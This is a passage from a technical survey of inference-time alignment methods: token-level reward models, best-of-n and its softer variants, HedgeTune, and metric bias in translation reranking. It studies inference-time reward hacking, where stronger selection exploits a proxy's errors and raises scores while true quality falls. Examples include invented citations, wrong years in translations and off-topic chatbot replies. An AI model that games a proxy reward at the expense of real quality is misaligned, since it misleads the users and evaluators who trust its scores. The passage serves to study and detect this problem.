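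Rashid and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view, that a fragment's value shouldn't depend on the base model at all. In their example, one beginning leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal chance, and another always leads to 4. Controlled decoding prefers the second, although only the first can reach 6. Their method, FaRMA, therefore trains the scorer to predict the reward of the best possible continuation. But the correct rule already prefers the first beginning at any reward weight above about 0.35, so the example doesn't require removing the base model from the calculation. The best continuation may also be extremely improbable, and the highest-scoring text among a huge number of possibilities is particularly likely to be one that the reward model overrates.

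When Mudgal and colleagues used controlled decoding to make a small PaLM 2 model more helpful and harmless, steering single tokens brought little improvement. The scorers were fairly noisy, identifying the response that people preferred in 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them. Sampling several blocks of up to 32 tokens and keeping the block with the highest value worked much better. Shorter blocks generally did worse, which suggests that the scorer is more reliable on longer stretches than on single tokens. Block selection still didn't match picking the best of many complete responses.

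### Reward models that score tokens

GenARM uses a reward model that has the form of a language model. The reward of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities that this model gives to its tokens. Xu and colleagues trained the model on ordinary preference pairs so that the preferred response gets the higher sum. In one example about dealing with disagreement, it gave high scores to "respect" and "kind" and low scores to "ignore" and "cruel". During decoding, the program multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the reward model's probability raised to a power, which sets how strongly the reward model affects the choice.

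They proved that a reward of this form can represent any ordinary reward model, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt and doesn't affect the tilted distribution. The proof is about complete texts, though. Multiplying the two probabilities at each step leaves out the average over future rewards, so sampling token by token may not produce that distribution.

GPT-4 compared GenARM and three other decoding methods with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 300 prompts. DPO retrains the model itself on the preference pairs. Transfer-Q extends each of 10 candidate tokens by 20 tokens before scoring the result, and CARDS, from the paper on cascade reward sampling, generates and selects short segments.

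| Method | Wins against DPO | Losses against DPO | Seconds for 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24.4% | 70.7% | 7.74 |
| Transfer-Q | 31.0% | 63.6% | 130.53 |
| CARDS | 37.9% | 54.0% | 87.09 |
| GenARM | 48.0% | 45.1% | 7.28 |

GenARM was the only one of the four methods to perform about as well as retraining. A 7-billion-parameter scorer could also guide a 70-billion-parameter model, closing more than 70% of the gap between that model and a version retrained with DPO. These results come from GenARM's designers, who used a language model to judge the outputs.

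Several later methods obtain the token scores differently. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) scores each token by the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after DPO training to its probability before. A token that rises from 0.01% to 0.1% therefore gets the same score as one that rises from 5% to 50%. According to the paper, the ratio may be badly fitted for low-probability tokens because DPO usually relies on small datasets. *LLMdoctor* (2026) derives token scores from how a large model's behaviour varies on preference data, then trains a small "doctor" model to guide the large "patient" model.

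A weight that suits one position can be too high for the next, as happened with the chatbot that used the relatedness reward. In *TARo*, Rai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a small router that sets the reward model's influence separately for each token. On reasoning tasks, they report improvements of up to 22.4% over the base model and up to 8.4% over earlier token-level methods. Their reward model was trained on step-by-step mathematics, but the method also improved results on clinical reasoning questions.

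### The cost of scoring every token

The added computation depends on the size of the scorer and how often it runs. Deng and Raffel's scorer reads text in one direction, so the program can store its earlier calculations and process just the new token for each candidate. Scoring 20 candidates still takes about 3.4 billion operations per generated token. GPT-2 Large uses only 1.4 billion, so adding the scorer brings the total to 3.4 times that of the base model alone. LLaMA 65B uses about 129 billion, so the same scorer adds only 3%.

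The scorer was less effective on the larger model. At weight 100, it lowered the toxicity score of LLaMA 65B from 0.337 to 0.232, and that of GPT-2 Large from 0.384 to 0.148. Deng and Raffel suggest that this may be because GPT-2 and LLaMA split text into tokens differently, which can distort the scores. They recommend using a small scorer from the same family as the base model.

FaRMA's scorer reads the text so far and scores every token in the vocabulary at once, so it doesn't need a separate call for each candidate. This reduced the average generation time on a summarisation dataset from 19.4 seconds to 2.99 seconds. GenARM also needs only one call per step, but it was just 6% faster than ARGS in the test above, so the time saved depends heavily on the setup.

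Scoring blocks of tokens can require fewer samples than scoring complete responses. When Mudgal and colleagues rewarded longer responses, choosing among 6 blocks at a time gave about the same length and KL divergence as choosing the best of 50 complete responses. Their scorer also worked on other PaLM 2 models without retraining, which is useful to a company that often replaces its base model.

### Two rewards and a user's choice

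A decoder can combine several learned rewards, and a user can change their weights without retraining anything. GenARM trains one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. When the two had equal weights, the language model answered a question about how to post tweets that look like the president's by advising against impersonation and suggesting a parody account. *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) put several goals into a single scorer that adapts to the user's preferences. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) calibrates the balance between a reward and a safety cost to a safety constraint, so nobody has to tune it by hand.

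Competing rewards can also show where a gain comes from. Mudgal and colleagues found that steering for helpfulness and harmlessness made responses longer. When they added a penalty that kept the length unchanged, the steered responses beat the base model's less often, so the gain may have come partly from length.

Image captions make the conflict between two rewards easy to measure. A caption should mention only objects that are in the picture (precision), and it should mention as many of them as possible (recall). A blind user who relies on a caption may care most about precision, while someone producing captions to train other models may want more detail. Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues, in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, a paper from the 2025 computer vision conference ICCV, let the user set the balance with

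score = w × precision reward + (1 − w) × recall reward.

The precision reward comes from a model trained on pairs of responses, one with invented objects and one without. For the recall reward, a program detects objects in the image and counts how many words in the caption match them. The decoder samples 30 candidate sentences from the base model, keeps the one with the highest score, and continues from there. It scores only full sentences because a fragment, such as one that ends mid-word, can score badly just for being incomplete. The score doesn't include the base model's probabilities, but they still limit the steering because they determine which sentences are likely to be sampled.

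These are the results for LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 images from the COCO collection:

| Weight on precision | Invented objects | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no rewards | 15.05% | 81.30% |
| 1 | 4.53% | 76.04% |
| 0.5 | 5.34% | 78.63% |
| 0.25 | 7.67% | 81.56% |
| 0 | 24.20% | 85.23% |

At a weight of 0.25, the captions contained half as many invented objects as with greedy decoding and had slightly better recall. The only drawback was the extra computing time. Dropping the precision reward altogether raised recall by less than 4 more points and tripled the share of invented objects. The recall reward doesn't penalize wrong objects, so adding guesses can raise it but never lower it. The published formula could also credit both "boat" and "ship" for the same vessel.

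The best weight also depended on the images. Mañas and colleagues found that a weight of 1 reduced invented objects without lowering recall on a second collection, AMBER, whereas the best weight for COCO was about 0.25. They attribute the difference to the number of detected objects, which averaged 21.4 per image in COCO and 9.9 in AMBER. The recall reward divides by that number, so each correctly named object adds about half as much reward in a COCO image, and the recall reward needs a higher weight there to have the same influence.

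## Why can picking the best of many samples make answers worse?

Best-of-n samples n complete responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. This avoids the problem of scoring unfinished text, but generating n responses takes n times as much compute as generating one.

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, note that best-of-n is limited by the quality of the base model and is open to reward hacking when the reward model is imperfect. The first limit also offers some protection, because best-of-n only chooses among responses that the base model wrote unaided. The chatbot that answered a question about coffee with a list of drinks gave that answer because the search built the list word by word. If the base model produces such a list once in 10,000 responses, the best of 64 will be a list in at most 0.64%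 of cases, however highly the proxy scores it. When best-of-n goes wrong, the result is therefore more likely to be a fluent answer with a fault that the proxy misses.

### How far best-of-n moves the model

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the responses, so overrating a response by 3 points has the same effect as overrating it by 0.3 if either is enough to rank it first. We can therefore replace each score with its percentile u, the share of the base model's responses that score lower. The percentile of a single random response is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n responses has a percentile below u only if all n do, which happens with probability uⁿ. The winner's percentile therefore has density n × u^(n−1) and mean n/(n + 1).

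The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density, ln n + (n − 1) × ln u. Because ln u averages −1/n for the winner,

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to 0.64 for 4 samples, 3.17 for 64 and 5.91 for 1,000. For comparison, controlled decoding reached divergences of 6 to 27 in the mathematics tests described earlier. The formula assumes that no two responses are the same, so in general it gives only an upper bound on the divergence. If a model always gives the same answer to a question, for example, best-of-n returns that answer and the divergence is zero.

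### The winner's curse

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n to an auction. The highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated the item's value, so the winner overpays, which economists call the winner's curse. Best-of-n similarly picks the response with the highest proxy score. That response is often good, but it is also disproportionately likely to be one that the proxy overrates.

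Overrating the winner doesn't by itself make the answers worse. Suppose each proxy score is the response's true quality plus a random error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, half of the winner's score is then quality and half is error. With more samples, the proxy overrates the winner by more, but the winner's true quality still rises, averaging 0.73 with 4 samples, 1.25 with 16 and 1.66 with 64.

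For quality to fall, the errors have to be worse among the highest scores. Imagine a reward model that ranks answers correctly except for the top 5%, which look excellent but are worthless, perhaps because they cite invented studies. Let the true reward equal u for percentiles below 0.95 and 0 above. The average true reward of the winner is then the integral of u × n × u^(n−1) from 0 to 0.95:

average true reward = n/(n + 1) × 0.95^(n+1).

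| Samples | Average proxy percentile | Chance that the winner is worthless | Average true reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.45 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 19% | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 56% | 0.39 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 96% | 0.04 | 3.17 |

The first few samples mostly replace mediocre answers with good ones. After that, another good answer adds little, but each new sample has a 5% chance of being worthless, and a single worthless answer gets picked over all the good ones. The result is still better than a single response with up to 13 samples, but worse with 14 or more.

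Khalaf and colleagues use a smoother example, in which the true reward is proportional to u¹² × (1 − u). It rises until the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero at the 100th. On a scale where the best possible response scores 1, the average true reward is 0.19 for a single sample, peaks at 0.68 with 12 or 13 samples and falls to 0.32 with 80.

### Is the decline inevitable?

Khalaf and colleagues define inference-time reward hacking for methods with a strength setting θ, such as the number of samples n, where increasing θ raises both the average proxy reward and the KL divergence. Hacking occurs if there is a setting θ† such that every higher setting gives a lower average true reward than θ† does, while the proxy reward and the divergence continue to rise. They call the largest such θ† the hacking threshold. In the worked example, however, the true reward keeps falling after n = 4, so every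 n from 4 upwards meets this condition and there is no largest one. The rest of the paper treats the threshold as the smallest such setting, where the true reward peaks.

Their main theorem concerns the shape of the curve. It has three assumptions:

- **Increasing θ favours higher scores consistently.** For any two settings, the ratio of the stronger setting's density to the weaker one's must rise with the proxy score. For best-of-n, going from 4 to 8 samples multiplies the density by 2 × u⁴, which does rise with u.
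- **So does a small increase in θ.** The rate at which the logarithm of the density changes with θ must be continuous and must rise with the proxy score. For best-of-n, it is 1/n + ln u.
- **The true reward has limits.** It must be bounded and can't be negative.

According to the theorem, the average true reward then changes direction at most once. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall (reward hacking), or fall and then rise, which Khalaf and colleagues call "reward grokking".

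The abstract claims more than the theorem shows. It calls the rise and fall "an inevitable property of a broad class of inference-time mechanisms", and the theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but the theorem also allows steady improvement. Best-of-n never declines with the bell-curve errors above or with a perfect proxy. With enough samples, the winner almost always comes from the very top of the proxy's ranking, so the eventual result depends on how good those responses actually are.

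The theorem is also too strong as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 for percentiles between 0.3 and 0.5 and between 0.98 and 0.99, and 0 everywhere else. This meets all three assumptions, yet the average true reward changes direction twice. It falls from 0.21 with one sample to 0.07 with six, rises to 0.25 with 69, and then falls towards zero. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with θ.

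For best-of-n, a narrower version holds: the average turns at most once if the true reward itself turns at most once along the proxy's ranking. Let r′(u) be the slope of the true reward at percentile u. The rate at which the average changes with n is then the integral of

r′(u) × (−ln u) × uⁿ.

Suppose the true reward rises up to percentile c and falls above it. Dividing the integral by cⁿ turns uⁿ into (u/c)ⁿ without changing the integral's sign. As n grows, this factor shrinks where u < c and the slope is positive, and grows where u > c and the slope is negative. So if the losses outweigh the gains at some n, they also do at every larger n.

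A corollary in the paper uses the true reward's slopes at the two ends of the ranking to predict how the average true reward changes as more samples are drawn. The slope at the top determines what eventually happens as the number of samples grows, but the slope at the bottom is a poor guide to what happens with the first few, because even a single sample can come from anywhere in the ranking. Suppose the true reward rises from 0 to 1 over the lowest tenth of the ranking and then falls steadily back to 0. Going from one sample to two lowers the average from 0.50 to 0.37, although the corollary predicts that it will rise before it falls.

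### Choosing less greedily

Soft best-of-n, which some of the same researchers had introduced earlier, also samples n responses but doesn't always return the one with the highest score. It picks response i with a probability proportional to

exp(λ × rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the response's proxy reward. At λ = 0, every response has the same chance. As λ grows, the method turns into ordinary best-of-n. This is the tilting rule applied to a pool of complete responses, with λ as the weight. With a very large pool, the result approaches exponential tilting of the base model's whole distribution.

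In the worked example with the worthless top 5%, choosing more softly from a pool of 64, with a λ of about 4.5 (applied to percentiles), gives an average true reward of about 0.59, compared with 0.04 for ordinary best-of-64. This prevents nearly all the damage, but best-of-4 reaches 0.62 with a sixteenth of the samples.

Soft best-of-n has two settings to choose, n and λ. Best-of-Poisson, which is new in the paper, has only one. The program draws a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with average μ, adds 1 so that there is at least one sample, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. Because μ can be any positive number, it controls the strength more finely than n, which has to jump from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. The density of the winner's percentile is

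(μu + 1) × exp(μ(u − 1)).

Khalaf and colleagues show that best-of-Poisson is very close to exponential tilting. When both methods reach the same average proxy percentile, the KL divergence of best-of-Poisson is at most 0.007 higher. For ordinary best-of-n, the largest gap is still only 0.023, at n = 3, so the main benefit of best-of-Poisson is its finer control.

Best-of-Poisson's near-optimality also refers to the proxy reward, not the true reward. In the worked example, its best setting is about μ = 3.5, or 4.5 samples on average, and gives a true reward of 0.60. This is slightly worse than the 0.62 from best-of-4, because some random draws produce larger pools, which are more likely to contain a worthless answer.

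### Finding the peak with HedgeTune

A user can see the proxy reward rise but can't see where the true reward peaks. HedgeTune, the paper's algorithm for finding the peak, therefore needs a set of responses with both proxy and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and searches for the setting at which a small increase no longer changes the average true reward. For best-of-n, this condition is

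∫ r(u) × (1 + n × ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0,

where r(u) is the true reward at percentile u and the integral runs from 0 to 1. At n = 4, the middle factor is negative below a percentile of 0.78 and positive above it. A slightly larger n takes probability from the lower range and gives it to the higher one, and at the peak, the gain and the loss in true reward cancel out. In the worked example, the condition reduces to n × (n + 1) = 19.5. The solution is 3.94, which HedgeTune rounds to 4.

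The condition for best-of-Poisson has the same form. The average of r(u) × (u − 1 + u/(μu + 1)) over the selected responses must be zero. For soft best-of-n, the covariance between true reward and proxy percentile must be zero. This covariance is calculated within each pool, weighting each response by its chance of selection, and then averaged over many pools. While it is positive, responses with higher proxy scores tend to be better, so a larger λ helps. Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover soft best-of-n and that standard estimates were numerically unstable for it.

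Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting the true scores from a language model acting as a judge, or from a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every response. With either, the "true" reward would still be a proxy, though a better one, and HedgeTune would find the best setting for that proxy, including its errors. The calibration needs to happen only once, and HedgeTune needs only the scores, not access to the model that generates the responses.

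A small calibration set gives little information about the effects of strong selection. With 64 samples, half of all winners come from the top 1.1% of the proxy's ranking. A set of 200 scored responses has only about two in that range, so a few unusual responses could greatly change the estimated curve.

Searching for a point where the curve is flat is also risky if the curve can turn more than once. If the true reward falls and then rises, the flat point is the worst setting. Anyone who has the scores can avoid both problems by estimating the average true reward for every n up to some limit and choosing the n with the highest average. The formula for the winner's percentile gives all of these averages from the same data.

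### Sixty thousand summaries of one post

In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues created the problem on purpose. They had a small Pythia model write 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, in which a 23-year-old asks for dating advice after an eight-year relationship. The paper lists the model's size as 1.4 billion parameters, although the published model it names has 1 billion. A reward model for summaries supplied the true scores. Using only one post avoided comparing scores across different prompts.

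For most summaries, the proxy score equaled the true score. Within the top 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%, the researchers reversed the relationship, so better summaries got lower proxy scores. They measured success as the probability that the chosen summary's true score beat a randomly chosen summary's by at least 10%, and tested up to 1,000 samples.

With best-of-n and best-of-Poisson, the true reward rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, and HedgeTune found the peaks. Even when only the top 5% was corrupted, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n at about 50 samples and above.

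The comparison favors soft best-of-n. Both methods get the same number of samples, but by 50 samples ordinary best-of-n may already be well past its peak, and a user with the true scores needed to tune λ could also have used them to tune n. Soft best-of-n is most useful when the number of samples is fixed in advance or can no longer be reduced. The researchers built the reward model's failure into the experiment, so it can't show how often real reward models fail in this way.

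### Proxies that learned from preferences

In the second experiment, the errors came from training. The design follows work by Leo Gao and colleagues on how true reward changes as optimisation increases. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for testing alignment methods. AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, served as the true reward.

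Khalaf and colleagues then trained much smaller proxies, with 44 million parameters, to predict which of two responses AlpacaRM scored higher. The training sets contained 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 pairs. For each size, one version had correct labels and another had 25% label noise, to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They used four random seeds for each of the eight combinations, which produced 32 proxies. Each proxy scored all the responses to 800 prompts.

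Some proxies caused reward hacking even without label noise, but noise made it more pronounced. Hacking was also more apparent with less training data, though proxies trained on more data weren't always safer. Some proxies conflicted with the true reward throughout, so the average true reward fell from the second sample on, and returning a random response worked best. The researchers offer one possible explanation, which they didn't test. A proxy trained on few examples may produce a misleading gain at small n, while the errors of one trained on many examples may lower the true reward right away.

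In some runs that used noisy labels from the sets of 20,000 and 80,000 pairs, the true reward fell or stayed flat at first, then suddenly rose at high sample counts. Someone who tested only low sample counts would have concluded that selection didn't work. Khalaf and colleagues left the cause of this late rise to future work.

Where reward hacking occurred, soft best-of-n with a suitable λ reached about the same maximum as the other two methods, then stayed almost flat as the number of samples grew. This supports using it to protect against sampling too much, but not to get better answers than a well-chosen n would give.

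### Do the results hold for larger models?

The formula for the winner's percentile doesn't depend on model size, so it applies to a commercial system as well as to a 1.4-billion-parameter model, provided the samples are independent. But model size can affect how closely the proxy tracks the true reward, especially among the highest-scoring responses, and this determines whether there is a peak and where it lies.

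Making the proxy more accurate raises the best n only slowly. In the worked example, the best n is roughly one divided by the square root of the share of worthless responses that the proxy scores highest. When that share is 5%, the best n is 4 and the average true reward is 0.62. At 1%, the best n is 9 or 10 and the average reward is 0.81. At 0.1%, the best n is 31 and the average reward is 0.94. Making these errors 50 times rarer therefore allows only about eight times as many samples. Real proxies won't fail in such a regular pattern, but rare errors among the top-scoring responses matter more as n grows, whatever the size of the model.

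The proxies in the second experiment were about 32 times smaller than the model they judged, which probably made them err more often than a typical reward model. The thresholds from these tests therefore shouldn't guide the choice of n for a larger system. In slides on the same work, Khalaf and colleagues report further tests with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two sets of difficult exam-style questions. These questions have known answers, so the true reward is correctness rather than another model's score. They report that tuning the strength of selection reduced reward hacking there too, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to tiny proxies.

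Researchers have kept working on this problem. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) calibrates a weighted combination of models on a small set of samples with known true scores, for visual question answering and mathematical reasoning. The calibrated combination improved steadily with more samples and outperformed best-of-n with various reward models. *From Curiosity to Caution*, by Yu, Wu and Block, proposes a pessimistic way of choosing among the samples, because best-of-n can get worse as n increases.

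## How can one tell better text from a higher score?

A decoder that searches for a high score will usually find one, so a higher score is not evidence that the text is better. The tests of ASTS had this weakness. There is stronger evidence from machine translation, where a reader can check a translation against its source and researchers have trained many models to score translations. Several teams have used these models' scores to steer decoding and then asked people whether the translations had improved.

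### Two ways to pick a translation

Quality-estimation reranking is best-of-n applied to translation. The proxy reward comes from a quality-estimation (QE) model, which scores each translation against the source text.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a measure that normally compares a translation with a human translation, called the reference. A new text has no reference, so the program compares each sampled translation with all the others and returns the one with the highest average similarity. If the samples are reasonable guesses at the right translation, one that is close to most of them is probably close to the right one. For n samples, this takes about n² comparisons, or some 16,000 for 128 samples, whereas reranking needs only 128 scores.

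Suppose a German sentence reports that a musician called Green left his band in 1970, three years after it was formed, and a model produces three translations:

| Candidate | QE score | Average similarity if the year counts | Average similarity if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: In 1970, three years after its foundation, Green quit the band. | 0.78 | 0.675 | 0.775 |
| B: Green left the band in 1980, three years after it was formed. | 0.86 | 0.650 | 0.850 |
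| C: Green left the band three years after it was formed, in 1970. | 0.84 | 0.725 | 0.825 |

In the third column, the similarities are 0.60 between A and B, 0.75 between A and C, and 0.70 between B and C, so MBR decoding picks C. If the measure ignores the year, B's similarity to each of the others rises by 0.2, and MBR decoding picks B even though A and C have the right year. The QE model also scores B highest, so reranking makes the same mistake.

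### Wrong years and misspelt names

The wrong year comes from a real case. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used MBR decoding to look for faults in COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations. They drew 100 samples for each of about 2,000 news sentences, translating between German and English. MBR decoding with COMET often chose translations with wrong numbers or names, even when most samples had them right.

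Genuine errors affected 7.2% of numbers with one version of COMET and 16.6% with another. The rates were 4.4% with BLEU and 4.6% with chrF++, two older measures that count matching words or characters.

To measure the fault directly, the researchers made one small change at a time to a good translation and recorded how far its average COMET score fell. Changing an ordinary noun lowered the score by 0.232 points on average, changing a name by 0.068 and changing a number by only 0.037. The gap was similar when they compared the translations with human references instead of samples, so poor samples weren't the only cause.

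In an earlier test by other researchers, COMET usually scored a correct translation above one with swapped numbers, but the two differed in little else. In a real pool of candidate translations, many things differ at once, and a slightly smoother phrase can raise the score more than a wrong year lowers it.

Amrhein and Sennrich then retrained COMET on about 61,000 extra examples with corrupted numbers or names and lower scores. This reduced the fault but didn't remove it. The retrained versions agreed with human rankings of translation systems almost exactly as well as the original. Agreement with people on ordinary output is therefore a poor test for this kind of fault, because the fault matters most once a search selects for it.

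### Same score, different quality

Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022), in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, compared several ways of choosing among candidates and had people rate the results from 1 to 5. Experts also marked errors in the output of the larger models. These are the results for English to Russian:

| Method | BLEU | COMET | Human rating | Critical errors |
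|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 23.9 | 0.536 | 3.62 | 49 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE | 20.3 | 0.621 | 3.25 | 80 |
| MBR decoding with COMET | 23.7 | 0.624 | 3.66 | 40 |
| Tuned reranking | 22.4 | 0.644 | 3.65 | 45 |
| Tuned reranking, then MBR | 23.2 | 0.674 | 3.72 | 45 |

COMET-QE is a version of COMET that needs no reference translation. Reranking with it raised the COMET score and lowered the human rating in all four of the study's translation settings, though one rating fell by only 0.01. In Russian, it reached almost the same COMET score as MBR decoding, but people rated its translations 0.41 points lower and experts found twice as many critical errors.

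Tuned reranking scores each candidate by a weighted sum of four QE models' scores and the translation model's log-probability, with weights chosen to maximise COMET on texts with human references. People rated its output above beam search in every setting, although the difference was statistically significant only for the two smaller models. Optimising a learned score can therefore improve translations. Combining several scores probably helped, since a candidate must do reasonably well on most of them to be chosen.

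### Metric bias

A common precaution is to steer with one metric and evaluate with another. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested whether this works. They drew 128 translations of each text from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, and chose among them with a range of metrics. The table compares greedy decoding with reranking by the QE model MetricX-QE, averaged over 14 language pairs:

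| Measure | Greedy decoding | Reranking with MetricX-QE |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-QE (lower is better) | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.90 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 84.4 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| COMET22 | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| chrF | 57.2 | 49.3 |

When translations were chosen by their MetricX-QE scores, scores improved on that metric and on six other learned metrics, including MetricX, XCOMET-XXL and CometKiwi23-XXL. But human raters found the translations worse than those from greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues call this effect metric bias. Choosing translations by a metric raises scores on that metric, and on others like it, by more than the quality improves.

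The human evaluation covered six language pairs with 400 passages each. Raters marked every error, and the same person rated all translations of a passage. Choosing translations by a single metric generally didn't beat greedy decoding, and in four combinations of metric and language pair it did significantly worse. Choosing by average rank across a group of learned and word-overlap metrics did significantly better.

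MBR decoding with most single metrics improved fluency in the languages with plentiful training data, but reduced accuracy in most language pairs. In Chinese user reviews, using MetricX cut the score for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the score for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. One source sentence said a seller hadn't shipped an item yet. The chosen translation said the seller didn't have it in stock, and both MetricX and XCOMET-XXL scored it above the correct greedy translation. MetricX compares a candidate only with the other samples, not the source, so a mistake that many samples share can raise a candidate's score.

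Earlier studies found that people preferred translations chosen by a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that older translation models had more room to improve in fluency, while newer ones are already fluent, so the losses in accuracy now outweigh the gains in fluency. If so, a reward that helped one base model may harm its successor. Their results come from one base model, with a single rater for each translation.

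### Later results from the WMT contests

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a contest that ranks systems first by automatic metrics and then by human evaluation. In August 2025, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that the automatic ranking might favour systems that used QE reranking or MBR decoding.

The human results, which Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) published in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, justified the warning. The system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one of the language pairs that humans evaluated. In the human evaluation, it tied for first in Korean and Italian and came second in Russian, but it placed between eighth and twelfth in Japanese. It was still the best system in the track with restricted training data.

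Its developers had trained it with two rewards, the metric XCOMET-XXL and a language-model judge called GEMBA. The automatic ranking used a smaller XCOMET model and a version of GEMBA run on other language models. Kocmi and colleagues think this overlap may explain the discrepancy.

The gap between automatic and human evaluation was largest for Egyptian Arabic. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first in the automatic evaluation, but human judges gave it 3.2 out of 100 and GPT-4.1 77.0. The organisers observed that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian. QE models would probably miss this error because their input usually doesn't specify the target language.

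The same conference also produced a counterexample. According to an abstract in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (2025), a method called Direct Quality Optimization trained a translation model on a QE model's judgements, and both automatic metrics and human evaluation confirmed that its translations improved.

Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) tested how well automatic scores pick the best of eight translations in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*. They used about 200 English texts each for Chinese and Russian, with the human ratings from 2025. QE models found the top-rated translation in 11% to 18% of cases, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a language model that compared the translations in pairs, found it in 20% of cases for Chinese and 36% for Russian.

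These figures probably understate how useful the QE models are on ordinary output. The contest's organisers had used automatic scores to decide which systems people should evaluate, which had removed most of the weak translations. Different human raters' scores for the same texts also had a correlation of only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.36 for Russian, which limits how well any automatic score can match them. But a decoder that picks the best of many good samples faces a similar problem, because the samples differ little in quality and a metric's errors can easily outweigh those differences.

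### Why a second metric can repeat the first one's mistakes

Suppose a proxy's score is the sum of true quality, an error shared with a second metric, and an error of its own, and that these three parts are independent and vary equally. If the selected text scores 3 points above average on the proxy, each part contributes 1 point on average. The second metric then rises by 2 points, although quality has improved by only 1. A metric that shares no error with the proxy would rise by 1 point on average, even if it is noisy on individual texts.

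Selection can also make the text worse without either metric showing it. If the error the two metrics share rises by 2 points and quality falls by 1, both metrics rise by 1. Testing more texts doesn't help, because an error that is always in the same direction doesn't average out.

Metrics that share errors usually share training data or a design. A second embedding model would probably also give the chatbot's list of coffee drinks a high score, but a test of whether the reply answers the question would not. A metric's name is an unreliable guide to what it shares with other metrics. XCOMET-XXL overrated the translation about stock, but COMET22 and CometKiwi23-XXL scored it below the greedy translation.

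A language model used as a judge isn't necessarily independent of the reward, even though it works differently from a similarity formula. The WMT25 organisers included GEMBA, one such judge, partly to reduce the bias towards reranked systems, but some contestants then used it as a reward. A judge may also favour fluent text, as the proxy does, particularly if both learned from similar human preferences.

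Judges also make errors. When Wu and colleagues reversed the order of two Chinese translations, the verdict changed 13.5% of the time with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 51.4% with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. They therefore ran every comparison in both orders, which balances out this bias but not a preference for a certain style. In their contest entry, Gemini 3.5 Flash also wrote half of the candidates it judged. Their tests used other systems' translations from the year before, so they can't show whether the model favours its own.

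### A practical test

A sound evaluation starts with a measure that wasn't used to steer, train or tune the system. To check whether this measure misses the same errors as the proxy, one can plant errors in good texts, as Amrhein and Sennrich did. For a summariser, one might change a date, swap two names or remove a "not". If neither score drops much, the separate measure can't detect that kind of error either, however well it agrees with people in general.

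The next step is to run the decoder on the same prompts at several weights or sample sizes and plot both the proxy and the independent measure. A single setting would miss the trend, and under best-of-n the true reward can rise and then fall while the proxy keeps rising. If the proxy rises while the independent measure stays flat, the extra steering is probably wasted, and if the independent measure falls, the text may be getting worse.

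When Fernandes and colleagues gave their larger models more candidates, COMET rose and the word-overlap scores fell. But word overlap can also fall when the wording changes without getting worse. In Russian, tuned reranking lowered BLEU by 1.4 points, yet experts found fewer serious errors. When the scores diverge like this, people still need to read the texts to judge whether they are better.

People should read a random sample of outputs to estimate average quality. They should also separately read the outputs with the highest proxy scores, because errors that the proxy rewards are most likely to appear there. If a fault affects 5% of these high-scoring outputs, reading 60 of them gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A fault that affects 1% takes about 300. Readers need the source or the user's question beside the text, because a wrong translation, like the one about stock, can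 read perfectly well on its own. They shouldn't know which method produced the text.

Human ratings need checking too. In the WMT25 evaluation of Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic script, some raters marked every word of a translation as an error because it was in the wrong script, while others failed to mark nonexistent words. A second evaluation of 40 documents changed the ranking of several systems. Having two people rate some of the same texts shows how far they agree. If the difference between two decoders is smaller than the raters' inconsistency, confirming it takes many more texts.

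## How does this differ from reward hacking in training?

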